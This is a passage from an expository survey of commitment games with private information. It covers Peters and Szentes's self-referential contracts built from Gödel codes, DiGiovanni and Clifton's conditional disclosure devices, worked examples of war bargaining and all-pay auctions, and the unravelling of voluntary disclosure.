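Whether players can support an agreement may depend on their beliefs. The first plan for the committee works if p is at most 2/3, but a free colleague who thinks p is 0.8 would lie. If the colleagues disagree about p, or don't know each other's beliefs, they may not be able to tell whether the plan will work.

The players can protect themselves by choosing an agreement under which honesty is best whatever anyone believes. In the trading example, a fixed price of 1/2 does this. Each trader can do no better than to accept when the price is favourable and refuse when it isn't, whatever the other does. The average gain is 1/8, or 75 percent of the maximum, compared with 84 percent for the best plan. The traders therefore lose little in this case by not relying on shared beliefs, although they would need some idea of the likely values to choose a sensible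 price.

Players may also agree about the types but misjudge each other's behaviour. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, repeats the 1983 analysis for traders who misjudge each other in predictable ways. The main conclusions broadly carry over if every plan must make honesty seem best to these traders, but the best plans now exploit their mistakes.

A second objection is that the random signal requires a sender who knows the players' types, and such a sender would in effect be a mechanism designer. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume a trustworthy randomization device that all players can use, but when they apply the 2013 theorem they let its signal depend on the types, which a public coin's signal cannot do. The four-part devices avoid this difficulty for two players, since the reports supply the types and the two numbers replace the coin.

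The numbers have to stay secret until both players have committed, and Kalai and colleagues suggest a way to do this without a trusted person to hold sealed envelopes. Each player openly submits a large integer that is the product of either two or three primes. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, only the player who constructed the integer can tell which. Afterwards each player reveals the factors, and the contract selects one outcome if both integers have the same number of prime factors and another if they don't. The type reports would need similar protection.

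The hardest objection to answer concerns how devices recognise each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that the devices in the 2013 theorem respond to the particular identity of the other devices, so they are as brittle as programs that compare texts. Ordinary contracts have the same feature. Kalai and colleagues describe an estate agent's office with many standard contracts, in which a sale goes ahead only if buyer and seller sign the same one. The two sides can settle on a contract by talking first. This is a good reply when asking which agreements could hold once the players have settled on one, but it is weaker as a prediction about players with private information, because a trader who argues for a particular contract may reveal something about its type.

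A fixed collection of devices also determines in advance what one device can read in another, and the theorem relies on this to keep type reports confidential. Peters and Szentes instead let players write any contract that a formal language can express, and let contracts read one another. Players can then generally support a smaller set of outcomes than a mechanism designer can.

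## Public contracts reveal what their authors know

In the model of Peters and Szentes, everyone can read all the contracts, and players can convey private information only through them. An agreement can therefore depend on a player's type only if that player offers different contracts for different types. The player's contract then reveals their type to everyone, including anyone who has decided not to cooperate.

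### Contracts as numbered texts

Peters and Szentes fix one language for all games and show that players can use it to write contracts that refer to each other, such as reciprocal tax laws. A simple alternative would be to list the unconditional laws a state could pass and add one called "reciprocal", which exempts the other state's residents if the other state chooses it too. Peters and Szentes object that the modeller is then supplying exactly the contract that produces the desired result. Different games would also need different additions. For example, if one state should exempt fully and the other partly, the list needs two new laws that name each other.

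Contracts are written in the language of arithmetic, which has numbers, addition, multiplication and logical words such as "and", "not" and "for every". Each finite text gets its own whole number, called its Gödel code. One method is to number the symbols and use those numbers as exponents of successive primes. Symbol 4 followed by symbol 2 then has the code 2⁴ × 3² = 144, and factorising 144 recovers the text. A contract that depends on another contract can therefore be written as a function of the other contract's code.

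Peters and Szentes call such a function definable if a formula in the language determines its values. With one opponent, a contract is a formula φ(n, b) that is true when the contract permits action number b against a contract with code n. The formula is always either true or false, even if the opponent's text is nonsense.

A reciprocal contract has to recognise a copy of itself. The obvious approach is to write "cooperate if the other contract has code n, otherwise defect" and to choose n so that it is the code of that very text. This generally fails, because changing n changes the text and therefore its code. Peters and Szentes use a substitution instead. Let [c] be the code of a text c, and let ⟨x⟩ be the text whose code is x. They start from a template with a blank, marked x:

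c_x(n) = cooperate if n = [⟨x⟩(x)], and defect otherwise.

Here ⟨x⟩(x) is the text produced by writing the number x in the blank of text number x. The template also has a code, say g. Writing g in the template's blank gives the contract c_g, which cooperates if the other contract is the text ⟨g⟩(g). Since text number g is the template, ⟨g⟩(g) is c_g itself. The contract therefore cooperates with copies of itself and defects against every other text. It is one finite line that contains the template's code, not its own, and it replaces the endless "exempt any state that exempts any state that exempts…".

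The same method produces contracts that refer to each other. *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems* (Szentes, 2015) gives an example in which two firms sell to a consumer who values one firm's product at 9 and the other's at 8.5, and only the consumer knows which product is worth more. Each firm's contract sets a price of 9 if the consumer reports preferring its product and 10 otherwise, as long as the other firm has offered the matching contract. If it hasn't, the price is 0. The two contracts come from two templates with two blanks each, and the firms fill the blanks with the codes of both templates. Together the firms earn 9, compared with at most 2 if they simply set prices. The firms have no private information for their contracts to reveal.

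When payoffs are known, Peters and Szentes prove a folk theorem. Without randomisation, definable contracts support a combination of actions if and only if it gives every player at least their minmax payoff, calculated for non-random punishments.

The contracts that Peters and Szentes use to support these outcomes are simple enough for a computer to carry out. They still prefer definable functions to programs, for two reasons. The first is that a program may run forever, which leaves it unclear what its owner has committed to. Allowing only programs that always stop would solve the problem, but they find that restriction arbitrary. They instead enlarge the set of contracts so that each has a definite result against every text, even if no computer could work it out.

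The second reason is that programs that compare texts are brittle. A definable contract can be less brittle, because it can accept any text that is provably equivalent to some contract c\* in a fixed system of axioms. It cannot recognise every text that describes the same function as c\*, although Peters and Szentes write that it can. For any statement of arithmetic, someone could write the text "c\*, and the statement is true", which describes the same function as c\* exactly when the statement is true. A contract that recognised all the equivalent texts would contain a formula that separates true statements of arithmetic from false ones, and Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that arithmetic has no such formula.

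### A contract for each type

When payoffs are private, the game has two stages. In the first, each player, knowing their own type, submits a contract, and everyone reads all the contracts. Each contract restricts its owner to a set of actions that depends on the codes of the other contracts. In the second stage, the players simultaneously choose actions from their sets. A set may contain a single action or all of the player's actions.

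In the first example of Peters and Szentes, the row player has two equally likely types and the column player has no private information. The row player's payoff comes first:

| Row player's type | Row player's action | Column plays b₁ | Column plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | a₁ | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **1** | a₂ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **2** | a₁ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **2** | a₂ | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Both players would get 3 if they played a₁ and b₁ when the row player is type 1, and a₂ and b₂ when it is type 2. In the default game they can't do this, because the column player doesn't know the type. In one equilibrium, type 1 plays a₁, type 2 plays a₂, and the column player chooses each of its actions half the time. The row player's expected payoff is then 1, and the column player's is 3.5.

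With contracts, they can coordinate. Type 1 offers a contract that commits it to a₁ if the column player's contract has a certain target code, and to a₂ otherwise. Type 2 offers the same contract with the two actions swapped. The column player's contract commits the column player to b₁ against type 1's contract and to b₂ against type 2's, and leaves both actions open against any other text. The three contracts refer to one another, and the players construct these references by substitution.

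The row player has no reason to deviate, since 3 is the most it can get and either type would get 0 by offering the other's contract. The column player is in a different position. The contract it reads reveals the row player's type, and against type 1 playing a₁ it would rather play b₂ and get 4. But it can only do this by offering a different contract, which won't have the target code. Type 1 must then play a₂ and type 2 must play a₁, so the column player gets 0 whatever it does. The punishment is different for each type, and this makes the column player's knowledge of the type useless. (A milder punishment would also be enough in this game. If both types punished with a₁, a deviator could get 4 against type 1 but nothing against type 2, for an average of 2.)

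The column player would prefer to have no contracts, because it gets 3.5 in the equilibrium of the default game and only 3 under the agreement. It accepts the agreement because the row player has already committed to the punishment.

### Two conditions for an equilibrium

Types can also share a contract, so that readers learn only that the author is one of those types. The contracts in an equilibrium divide each player's types into groups, and Peters and Szentes call this division an information partition. As Szentes notes, types that share a contract reveal less but have to make the same commitment.

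This is one reason to leave some actions open. Two types with the same contract can still act differently later, so a deviator cannot tell from the contract exactly what they will do. Szentes suggests that such considerations may help explain why real contracts are often incomplete. Employment contracts, for example, often fix a wage but leave the bonus to the employer.

Peters and Szentes prove that an allocation μ can be an equilibrium if and only if there are groups, sets of permitted actions and punishments that satisfy two inequalities. Their theorem covers players who don't randomise over contracts, and it extends easily to players who randomise over actions in the second stage. Let xᵢ(tᵢ) be the expected payoff of type tᵢ under the agreement, let g₋ᵢ be the groups that the other players' contracts reveal, and let rᵢ(t) be the set of actions that player i's contract leaves open when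 the types are t. The first inequality must hold for all types tᵢ and sᵢ of each player:

xᵢ(tᵢ) ≥ E[ max over aᵢ in rᵢ(sᵢ, t₋ᵢ) of E[uᵢ(t, aᵢ, μ₋ᵢ(sᵢ, t₋ᵢ)) | tᵢ, g₋ᵢ] | tᵢ ].

The inequality means that no type gains by offering another type's contract. The right-hand side is the payoff of an imitator who offers the contract of type sᵢ, reads the other contracts, and then picks the best permitted action for its true type. The inner average is over what the imitator still doesn't know after reading, and the outer average is over what it might read. If sᵢ is the same as tᵢ, the inequality also requires players who keep to the agreement to choose their best permitted action. Ordinary incentive compatibility is weaker because it considers only liars who then act exactly as the type they imitate would.

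The second inequality deals with players who offer a contract that none of their types should offer:

xᵢ(tᵢ) ≥ max over fᵢ of E[ max over aᵢ in fᵢ(g₋ᵢ) of E[uᵢ(t, aᵢ, τ₋ᵢ(fᵢ, t₋ᵢ)) | tᵢ, g₋ᵢ] | tᵢ ].

Here fᵢ is the deviator's commitment, which specifies a set of actions for each combination of groups it might read. The others respond with τ₋ᵢ, which they must choose from the sets their contracts allow after a deviation. The inequality means that no type gains by deviating, even if it picks its best commitment and then the best action that commitment permits.

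Interim individual rationality also compares the agreement with a deviator's best reply to a punishment, but it has the deviator choose one action against all the types the others might have, whereas here the deviator can choose a separate action for each group. The average payoff from these separate best replies is at least as high as the payoff from the best single reply, so the new condition is at least as demanding. Any agreement that satisfies both inequalities also meets the conditions in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, but the converse is not true.

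If all types of every player share one contract, a deviator learns nothing from the contracts, and the second inequality reduces to interim individual rationality. But then no player's action can depend on another player's type. The players avoid this trade-off if types are independent and each player's type affects only that player's payoff. Peters and Szentes prove that contracts then support every outcome a mechanism designer could.

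### One punishment for every deviation

The easier half of the proof shows that the two inequalities are sufficient. Each contract works like Tennenholtz's general program, but it accepts any contract that one of the other players' types should offer, and it restricts its owner to a set of actions instead of choosing one. If two types make the same commitment but need to identify themselves, one of them adds a trivially true clause, such as k + 1 > k, which changes the code but not the commitment.

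The harder half is to show that no other contracts could support anything more. A contract can depend on the whole text of the deviator's contract, so it might punish each deviation differently. Suppose a deviator and a punisher each choose heads or tails, and the deviator gets 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match. If the punisher commits to heads, the deviator chooses tails and gets 1. A punisher whose contract always copied the deviator's choice would hold the deviator to 0, which is less than the minmax payoff without randomisation.

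Peters and Szentes prove a lemma that rules this out. For any contracts the others have offered, there is one fixed punishment that the deviator can face while making any commitment it wants, as long as it words its contract in the right way. In the example, the deviator can write a contract that computes how the punisher's contract responds to the deviator's own text, and then chooses the opposite. This contract is valid because substitution lets the text refer to itself, and it earns the deviator 1. Therefore, no definable contract can copy every opponent.

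Szentes sketches the general argument for two players without private information. A punishment is compatible with a commitment if the deviator can write some contract that leads to both. If no punishment were compatible with every commitment, the deviator could list, for each punishment, a commitment incompatible with it. The list would be finite because the players have finitely many actions, so the deviator could include it in a contract that computes which punishment it will face and makes the commitment listed beside it. This contract would lead to both the punishment and the commitment, which contradicts their being incompatible. Some punishment must therefore be compatible with every commitment. With private information, the argument is the same except that a punishment specifies a response for each group.

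To prove that players cannot support an allocation, one has to show that every possible set of contracts fails. The lemma reduces this to checking fixed punishments. Peters and Szentes contrast this with abstract devices and programs built for a particular purpose, which can show that many outcomes are possible but not that the rest are impossible.

A simpler argument is enough when nothing restricts how the other players choose from the action sets left to them. A deviator can always leave all its own actions open and choose its best reply after reading the other contracts. In this case no other deviation does better, so this one determines the limit. But the theorem also covers equilibria in which the others' choices after a deviation must be best replies. A deviator might then gain by restricting its own actions, just as a firm that commits to a high output can induce its rival to produce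 less. The lemma is needed to show that players cannot use contracts to tailor punishments to each such commitment, although their later choices can still depend on it.

### When only some types reveal themselves

Peters and Szentes also describe a game with three types that is meant to show contracts achieving something between the default game and what a mechanism designer could do. The payoffs in their 2009 draft don't quite produce this result. Types 1 and 2 would gain by offering type 3's contract, and contracts could in fact support the designer's outcome. The pattern does appear if type 3's payoffs are changed as follows, with all three types equally likely:

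| Row player's type | Row player's action | Column plays b₁ | Column plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | a₁ | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **1** | a₂ | 0, 4 | 2, −1 |
| **2** | a₁ | 2, −1 | 0, 4 |
| **2** | a₂ | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **3** | a₁ | 0, 2 | 3, 2 |
| **3** | a₂ | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

In one equilibrium of the default game, the column player and types 1 and 2 of the row player choose each of their actions half the time, while type 3 plays a₁. A mechanism designer could instead ask the row player for its type and tell the players to use a₁ and b₁ for type 1, a₂ and b₂ for type 2, and a₁ and b₂ for type 3. Each type would then get 3, its highest possible payoff, so it would have no reason to lie. The column player would expect (3 + 3 + 2)/3 = 8/3. It would not refuse, because the row player could then punish it by randomising equally, which would limit it to 7/3.

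Contracts cannot support the designer's outcome. That outcome requires the column player to act differently against types 1 and 2, so those types have to offer different contracts. The column player can then deviate by leaving both its actions open and choosing once it knows whether it faces type 1 or type 2. Whatever punishment the row player uses, the column player can secure at least 19/6 against each of these types, and it always gets 2 against type 3. Its average payoff is therefore at least 25/9, slightly more than the 8/3 it gets by cooperating.

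The players can still improve on the default game. Types 1 and 2 offer the same contract, which leaves both actions open, while type 3 offers a contract that commits it to a₁. The column player offers a contract that commits it to b₂ against type 3's contract and leaves both actions open otherwise. If the column player faces the shared contract, both players act as they would in the default game.

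| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Column player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Default game** | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 7/3 |
| **Contracts, with types 1 and 2 sharing one** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7/3 |
| **Mechanism designer** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8/3 |

No type gains by offering another's contract. Type 1 would get −1 and type 2 would get 0 from type 3's contract, and type 3 would get 1.5 from the contract that types 1 and 2 share. A column player who deviates learns only whether it faces type 3, which doesn't help, because its payoff against type 3 is always 2. Type 3 can therefore reveal itself safely. Types 1 and 2 each get 2 less than in the designer's outcome because they share a contract to keep the column player from telling them apart.

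### Whether publicity is to blame

Peters and Szentes conclude that players achieve less than a mechanism designer could because public contracts reveal information, not because too few contracts are available. The three-type game supports the second part of this claim. In any language, however rich, the column player can respond to the difference between types 1 and 2 only if the row player's text differs between them, and a deviator can read the same text.

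Szentes restates their theorem without using a contract language. Players can support the same allocations with definable contracts as a mechanism designer could achieve if all reports were public and players who refused to take part could make their actions depend on what the others reported. A designer who had to use public reports would therefore face the same limit as the players, which is strong evidence that the contract language doesn't cause it.

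A comparison with a less expressive contract language supports the same conclusion. Peters (2011), in *On the Revelation Principle and Reciprocal Mechanisms in Competing Mechanism Games*, allows only a small collection of contracts. A reciprocal contract contains an agreed rule and a punishment for each possible deviator, and applies the rule if everyone has offered the contract intended for them. After the contracts become public, each player privately sends every other player a report of its type and a number between 0 and 1. The numbers serve to randomise, as in the devices of Kalai and colleagues.

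All types of a player offer the same contract in this model, so the contracts reveal nothing. If someone deviates, the others keep reporting honestly to each other so that they can coordinate the punishment, but they send the deviator arbitrary messages. Peters proves that any number of players can support every allocation that a mechanism designer with enforceable punishments could. *Reciprocal Mechanisms*, a later version of Peters's work, characterises the outcomes for perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which also requires players to act sensibly after unexpected moves.

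These contracts are as public as those of Peters and Szentes. Publicity is therefore harmful only if the contracts themselves have to convey the private information, and a private channel removes the problem. This makes the original conclusion more precise, since Peters and Szentes attribute the limit to public contracts in a model where players have no other way to communicate.

Peters and Szentes's claim that the set of feasible contracts is not responsible for the limit on supportable outcomes also needs a qualification. Adding contracts would not help, but removing some might, because deviators can use the available contracts too. The fixed collection of devices in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* supports more outcomes because none of them lets a deviator act on a type report. In Peters and Szentes's model, every player can write a contract that does this, or leave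 its actions open until it has read the other contracts.

Celik and Peters find that revealing information through contracts can enlarge the set of possible agreements when players cannot enforce punishments. For enforceable punishments, DiGiovanni and Clifton see the weakness of Peters and Szentes's contracts in their revealing types unconditionally, which leaves the player who has to punish open to exploitation. In the three-type game, type 1's own contract would identify it before it knew whether the column player had offered the agreed contract. Type 1 could make its action depend on what the column player offered, but its type would be revealed either way.

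## Disclosure on condition of commitment

If every type of a player uses the same contract, the contract does not reveal the player's type, but the agreed actions can then depend on that type only if the players have another way to communicate it. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* adds a way to disclose types only to players who have accepted the agreement. Players can prove their types, for example by admitting inspectors, and their devices control who sees the proof. Under these assumptions, every feasible and interim individually rational payoff is an equilibrium payoff. Incentive compatibility, the third condition in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, is no longer required because no type can imitate another.

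In the example of the two colleagues who must send someone to a committee meeting, they could originally only report how busy they were. Their plan failed if the probability of being free was above 2/3, because a free colleague would claim to be busy. If they can show each other their diaries, the plan works at every probability.

### A device with two parts

Disclosure is verifiable if players can withhold information but cannot fake it. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, a player discloses a set of types that must include its true type. A country with a strong army can disclose "strong" or the uninformative "weak or strong", but it can't disclose "weak". The theorem requires only that each player can either prove its exact type or disclose nothing.

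Every type of a player submits the same device, and the type enters the device as a private input. Reading the device therefore reveals nothing about its owner. (Whether a real program can keep its owner's type out of its readable code is a separate problem.)

The device has a disclosure function, which decides who sees the proof, and a response function, which chooses an action. Let dⱼ be the device that player j is supposed to submit, d′ⱼ the one it does submit, and c a random signal that all devices can read. Player i's device then works as follows:

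yᵢⱼ = 1 if d′ⱼ = dⱼ, and 0 otherwise;

rᵢ = μᵢ(t, c) if d′ⱼ = dⱼ for every other player j, and τᵢ(c) otherwise.

If yᵢⱼ is 1, player i proves its type to player j. The action μᵢ(t, c) is player i's part in the agreed allocation, and τᵢ(c) is its part in punishing whoever deviated. The punishment may also depend on the punishers' types.

Both functions depend on which devices the others submitted, but not on what those devices disclose. This prevents a circle in which each player discloses only after the other has. With three players, if player 3 submits the wrong device, players 1 and 2 still prove their types to each other and can use those types in the punishment, but they disclose nothing to player 3.

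### Why no type deviates

If everyone submits the agreed device, everyone learns all the types and plays the agreed actions. A player cannot obtain another type's treatment by copying that type's device, since all types already submit the same one and it proves the true type. The only possible deviation is to submit a different device. A deviator of type tⱼ then chooses some action a′ⱼ without knowing the others' types, and the others carry out the punishment τ₋ⱼ. Its expected payoff satisfies

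E[uⱼ(t, a′ⱼ, τ₋ⱼ(t₋ⱼ)) | tⱼ] ≤ max over aⱼ of E[uⱼ(t, aⱼ, τ₋ⱼ(t₋ⱼ)) | tⱼ] ≤ xⱼ(tⱼ),

where xⱼ(tⱼ) is its payoff from the agreement. The last step is the definition of interim individual rationality.

The argument depends on keeping the deviator ignorant of the other player's type. In the three-type game that showed the limits of public contracts, suppose the row player punishes by playing a₂ if it is type 1 and a₁ if it is type 2. A column player who doesn't know the type expects (4 − 1 + 2)/3 = 5/3 from either of its actions. A column player who knows the type gets 4 against each of the first two types, for an average of 10/3. The agreement gives the column player 8/3, so the punishment deters a deviator only if the row player's type stays hidden. Conditional disclosure reveals the type only to a column player who cooperates, so the players can achieve what a mechanism designer could.

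A deviator need not disclose anything, so the players still have to punish deviators without knowing their types. Disclosure therefore does not help in the example with punishments L and R, where the two types' payoffs from a deal must still add up to at least 4.

With conditional disclosure, players can always attain some ex post efficient payoff. Starting from any Bayesian equilibrium of the default game, they can replace each inefficient outcome with an efficient one that makes nobody worse off. Every type then gets at least its equilibrium payoff, and the others can deter a deviation by playing their equilibrium strategies. Without disclosure, this argument would fail because the improved outcomes might tempt some types to lie. DiGiovanni and Clifton conclude that players can attain any ex post efficient payoff, but this is too strong. An agreement that gives one country all of a disputed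 territory is efficient, but the other country may prefer to fight.

The proof also needs a correction when the punishment is random. All devices read the signal c, so a deviator's device could compute which punishment the signal selects and play the best reply to it. Each player must therefore draw its punishment in advance and hide it from the other devices, as in the model of Kalai and colleagues. With several punishers, the signal that coordinates them must stay hidden from the deviator.

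### Whether players could support anything else

DiGiovanni and Clifton also state the converse, that every equilibrium payoff is feasible and interim individually rational. Feasibility is immediate because the devices produce a lottery over actions for each combination of types. To prove interim individual rationality, they suppose an equilibrium violates it for player j. Then, whatever the others do, some type of player j has an action that would earn it more than the equilibrium does. They let this type submit a device that plays that action and calculate the type's payoff as if the other players' behaviour stayed the same.

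But the others' devices can read the new device and react to it. In the game of heads or tails, for example, the deviator gets 1 if the choices differ and 0 otherwise. A punisher who randomises equally holds the deviator to 1/2, and no fixed punishment does better. But if the deviator can submit only a device that plays heads or a device that plays tails, and the punisher's device reads it and plays the same side, the deviator gets 0, even if it chooses between the two devices at random. An agreement that pays this player 1/4 is therefore an equilibrium, although it violates interim individual rationality, so the converse is false for commitment games in general.

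The repair is to let every player decline to commit and choose its action privately. This option also makes interim individual rationality necessary when players can only report their types. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* describes the option in a footnote, but the proof does not use it. If an agreement violated interim individual rationality, some type would use the option to refuse it. A player that refuses must also be able to keep its type secret, which the model already allows.

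Peters and Szentes reach a similar conclusion because their contract language is rich enough to let a deviator evade any attempt to tailor the punishment to its commitment. Some such assumption is necessary, because if players had to submit a readable device chosen from a short list, the threat of tailored punishments could make them accept worse agreements than the theorem allows.

### Two countries on the brink of war

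DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate the theorem with a model of war adapted from Slantchev and Tarar's *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*. Two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. The winner takes the whole territory, and both sides suffer losses from the fighting. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak.

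Suppose that a strong country 2 wins with probability 0.7, a weak one wins with probability 0.3, and war costs each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to a strong country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one. Country 1 has two sensible offers. An offer of 0.6 satisfies both types and leaves country 1 with 0.4. An offer of 0.2 satisfies only the weak type, leaving country 1 with 0.8 if country 2 is weak and with a war worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 if it is strong. If q is the probability that country 2 is strong, the low offer is better when

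0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q > 0.4,

which means when q is below 2/3. At q = 1/2, the low offer is worth 0.5 to country 1. It therefore offers 0.2, and a strong country 2 fights. Slantchev and Tarar call this a risk-return trade-off. Country 1 accepts some risk of war in return for better terms if there is peace.

War destroys 0.2 in total, so both countries could gain by dividing the territory according to their chances of winning, with 0.7 going to a strong country 2 and 0.3 to a weak one. Each type of country 2 would then get 0.1 more than it would by fighting. But this agreement is not incentive compatible, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong.

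Contracts without disclosure can prevent war in some cases. Country 2 could commit to fight unless it receives 0.6, whatever its type. At q = 1/2, fighting both types is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 to country 1, the same as it keeps if it gives in. If country 2 is less likely to be strong, country 1 prefers to fight, since fighting is worth more than 0.4 (0.44 at q = 0.4). Without disclosure, any agreement that always avoids war must give both types the same share on average. The strong type needs at least 0.6, so no such agreement exists when q is below 1/2. With disclosure, country 1 can receive 0.7 against the weak type and 0.3 against the strong type, which is 0.1 more than it gets from fighting both types, at every q.

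The example becomes harder when inspection also exposes country 2 to attack. Suppose that country 2 has a weak point in one of two places, which country 1 considers equally likely, and that inspectors who assess the army will also see which place it is. Country 1 can make one sneak attack, whether or not there is a war. If the attack hits the weak point, country 1 gains 0.1 and country 2 loses 0.2. If it misses, country 1 loses 0.15. Country 1 won't attack blindly, because it would expect to lose 0.025. After an inspection, it would attack and hit the weak point.

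If a strong country 2 opens itself to inspection, it gets an offer of 0.6 but then loses 0.2 when country 1 attacks the weak point it has seen. That leaves country 2 with 0.4, but it would get 0.6 by staying closed and fighting. Country 1 may promise not to attack, but once it has seen the weak point, it has a reason to break the promise.

Conditional devices solve this problem. Country 1's device commits it never to attack and to offer country 2 0.7 if country 2 proves strong and 0.3 if it proves weak. Country 2's device admits inspectors only if country 1 has submitted this device, and otherwise rejects every offer. Country 1 still learns where the weak point is, but only after it has given up the ability to exploit it.

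| At q = 1/2 | Weak country 2 | Strong country 2 | Country 1, on average | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No disclosure** | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | if country 2 is strong |
| **Unconditional disclosure by both types** | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | never |
| **Conditional disclosure** | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | never |

Neither side gains by deviating from the conditional agreement. A weak country 2 cannot prove that it is strong, and if it refuses inspection, country 1 offers it nothing, so country 2 fights and gets 0.2. If country 1 submits a device that leaves it free to attack, it learns nothing and has to fight, for an average of 0.4. But the theorem doesn't determine how the countries share the savings. Conditional devices could also support shares of 0.6 for country 1 and 0.2 for country 2, which would give country 1 all the savings.

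Conditional disclosure is necessary here because country 2 cannot prove its strength without exposing its weak point. If inspectors could check the army alone, ordinary disclosure could work. DiGiovanni and Clifton compare country 2 to a firm that conceals harmless information because disclosing it would also expose a secret technology. They suggest that AI agents may face the same problem if they can prove something about themselves only by sharing all of their source code or neural network parameters.

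### When voluntary disclosure is enough

Players who can prove their types often have a reason to do so without any agreement. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed this in 1981 for sellers who know the quality of their goods. Suppose a good is worth 1, 2 or 3 dollars with equal probability, and buyers pay what they expect it to be worth. If no seller discloses anything, the price is 2, so a seller whose good is worth 3 proves it. Buyers then infer that a silent seller's good is worth 1 or 2 and pay 1.50, so a seller whose good is worth 2 proves it too. Buyers can now infer that a silent seller's good is worth 1. Economists call this unravelling.

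Voluntary disclosure could make conditional devices unnecessary. In the war example without a weak point, country 1 can assume that country 2 is weak if it refuses inspection. A strong country 2 therefore has a reason to admit inspectors, and the countries avoid war.

With these numbers, though, a strong country 2 has only a weak reason to prove its strength, because doing so gets it an offer of 0.6, exactly what it gets by fighting. If q is below 2/3, there is another equilibrium in which neither type of country 2 admits inspectors, country 1 offers 0.2, and the strong type fights. Even a small cost of inspection would rule out the peaceful equilibrium. The conditional agreement avoids this problem because it gives the strong type 0.7.

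Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, give a general condition for full disclosure. They ask which types would like the others to mistake them for which other types. Let v(s | t) be the payoff of type t if the others believe that it is type s and act accordingly, while it makes its own best reply. Type t wants to masquerade as type s if

v(s | t) > v(t | t).

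These wishes form a diagram with an arrow from each type to every type it wants to be mistaken for. A worst-case type in a group is one that no other type in the group wants to be mistaken for, such as the lowest-quality type in a group of sellers. If a player makes a vague statement that several types could truthfully make, the other players can assume that the player is the worst-case type among those types, so no type gains by being vague.

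A worst-case type exists in every finite group if and only if the arrows never form a cycle. Hagenbach and colleagues prove that, when there are no cycles, an equilibrium with full disclosure exists if and only if each type can make a statement for which it is the worst case. This is always possible if every type can prove exactly what it is. The absence of cycles guarantees only that such an equilibrium exists, although DiGiovanni and Clifton describe it as a guarantee of full unravelling. The players may also have an equilibrium without disclosure, as in the war example.

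The weak point creates a cycle because a strong country 2, wherever its weak point is, wants country 1 to believe that it is in the other place, so that the attack misses. No single belief about a silent country 2 deters every type from staying silent. Country 1 can attack only one place, so at least one of the two places faces an attack with probability 1/2 or less. A strong country 2 with its weak point there loses at most 0.1 on average by staying silent, compared with 0.2 by disclosing. Therefore no equilibrium has full disclosure.

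A cycle doesn't always prevent disclosure. In another example from Hagenbach and colleagues, an adviser has evidence in favour of one of two policies and may secretly prefer the other. An adviser who prefers policy A but has evidence for B and one who prefers B but has evidence for A each want to be mistaken for the other. The decision maker can still obtain the evidence by keeping the status quo whenever the adviser stays silent. This works if the adviser likes the status quo less than either policy and the decision maker likes it at least as much as a random choice between them. Without commitment, the decision maker must be willing to carry out this punishment under some belief about the silent adviser, whereas a commitment device could carry it out regardless.

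Unravelling can also fail for reasons unrelated to cycles. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention models in which disclosure is costly, and others in which players cannot tell whether a silent player is choosing to hide its type or has no means of proving it.

Players who can prove any true statement, however precise or vague, may also fail to reach a settlement that would benefit both sides. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a village whose warriors are stronger the higher they camp on a mountain, and an enemy who would use any information about their position to land nearby. In one equilibrium, villages above about 0.38 on a strength scale from 0 to 1 disclose their strength, and the rest stay silent. The enemy offers the silent villages nothing and they fight, even though some of them and the enemy would both have been better off settling.

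### An auction in which bidders prefer secrecy

In an all-pay auction the highest bidder wins but every bidder pays. Economists use it to describe research races and advertising competition, where losers cannot recover what they spent. *Information sharing in contests* (Kovenock, Morath and Münster, 2010) studies two firms that each know their own value for the prize and can prove it to the other before bidding.

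Suppose that the two values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If neither firm discloses its value, a firm with value s bids s²/2 and expects a profit of s²/2. If only one firm discloses, the formulas of Kovenock and colleagues give it an expected profit of

s × e^(−1/s),

which is lower at every value above 0. A firm with value 1 expects 0.37 instead of 0.5. Its disclosure makes strong rivals bid more aggressively, so that a rival with value 1 bids 0.63 instead of 0.5. Keeping the value secret is also better if the other firm discloses. When the firms decide separately, before they know their values, whether to commit to disclosure, secrecy is therefore the better choice whatever the other firm does.

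If the firms decide whether to disclose after learning their values, an equilibrium without disclosure still exists, but so does one with full disclosure, so unravelling is possible but not certain. In the full-disclosure equilibrium, a firm whose rival unexpectedly stays silent assumes that the rival's value equals its own, and bids so aggressively that the rival gains nothing from silence. Every type is then indifferent between disclosing and staying silent.

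An agreement in which each firm discloses only if the other does would not raise profits either. The firms would still compete after disclosing, and Kovenock and colleagues show that the firms expect the same profits whether both disclose or neither does.

DiGiovanni and Clifton make disclosure depend on a commitment about bids as well. The firms prove their values to each other, then the one with the higher value makes a token bid and the other bids nothing. If both bid nothing, a coin toss would decide the winner. A firm with value s has the higher value with probability s and then wins a prize worth s, so it expects a profit close to s², twice what it gets by competing. Without verifiable disclosure, the firm with the lower value would claim a higher one.

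| Arrangement | Profit at value 0.5 | Profit at value 1 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither discloses** | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| **Only this firm discloses** | 0.068 | 0.368 | 0.110 |
| **Both disclose, then compete** | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| **Neither discloses, and both commit to bid nothing** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Both disclose and commit to their bids** | almost 0.25 | almost 1 | almost 0.333 |

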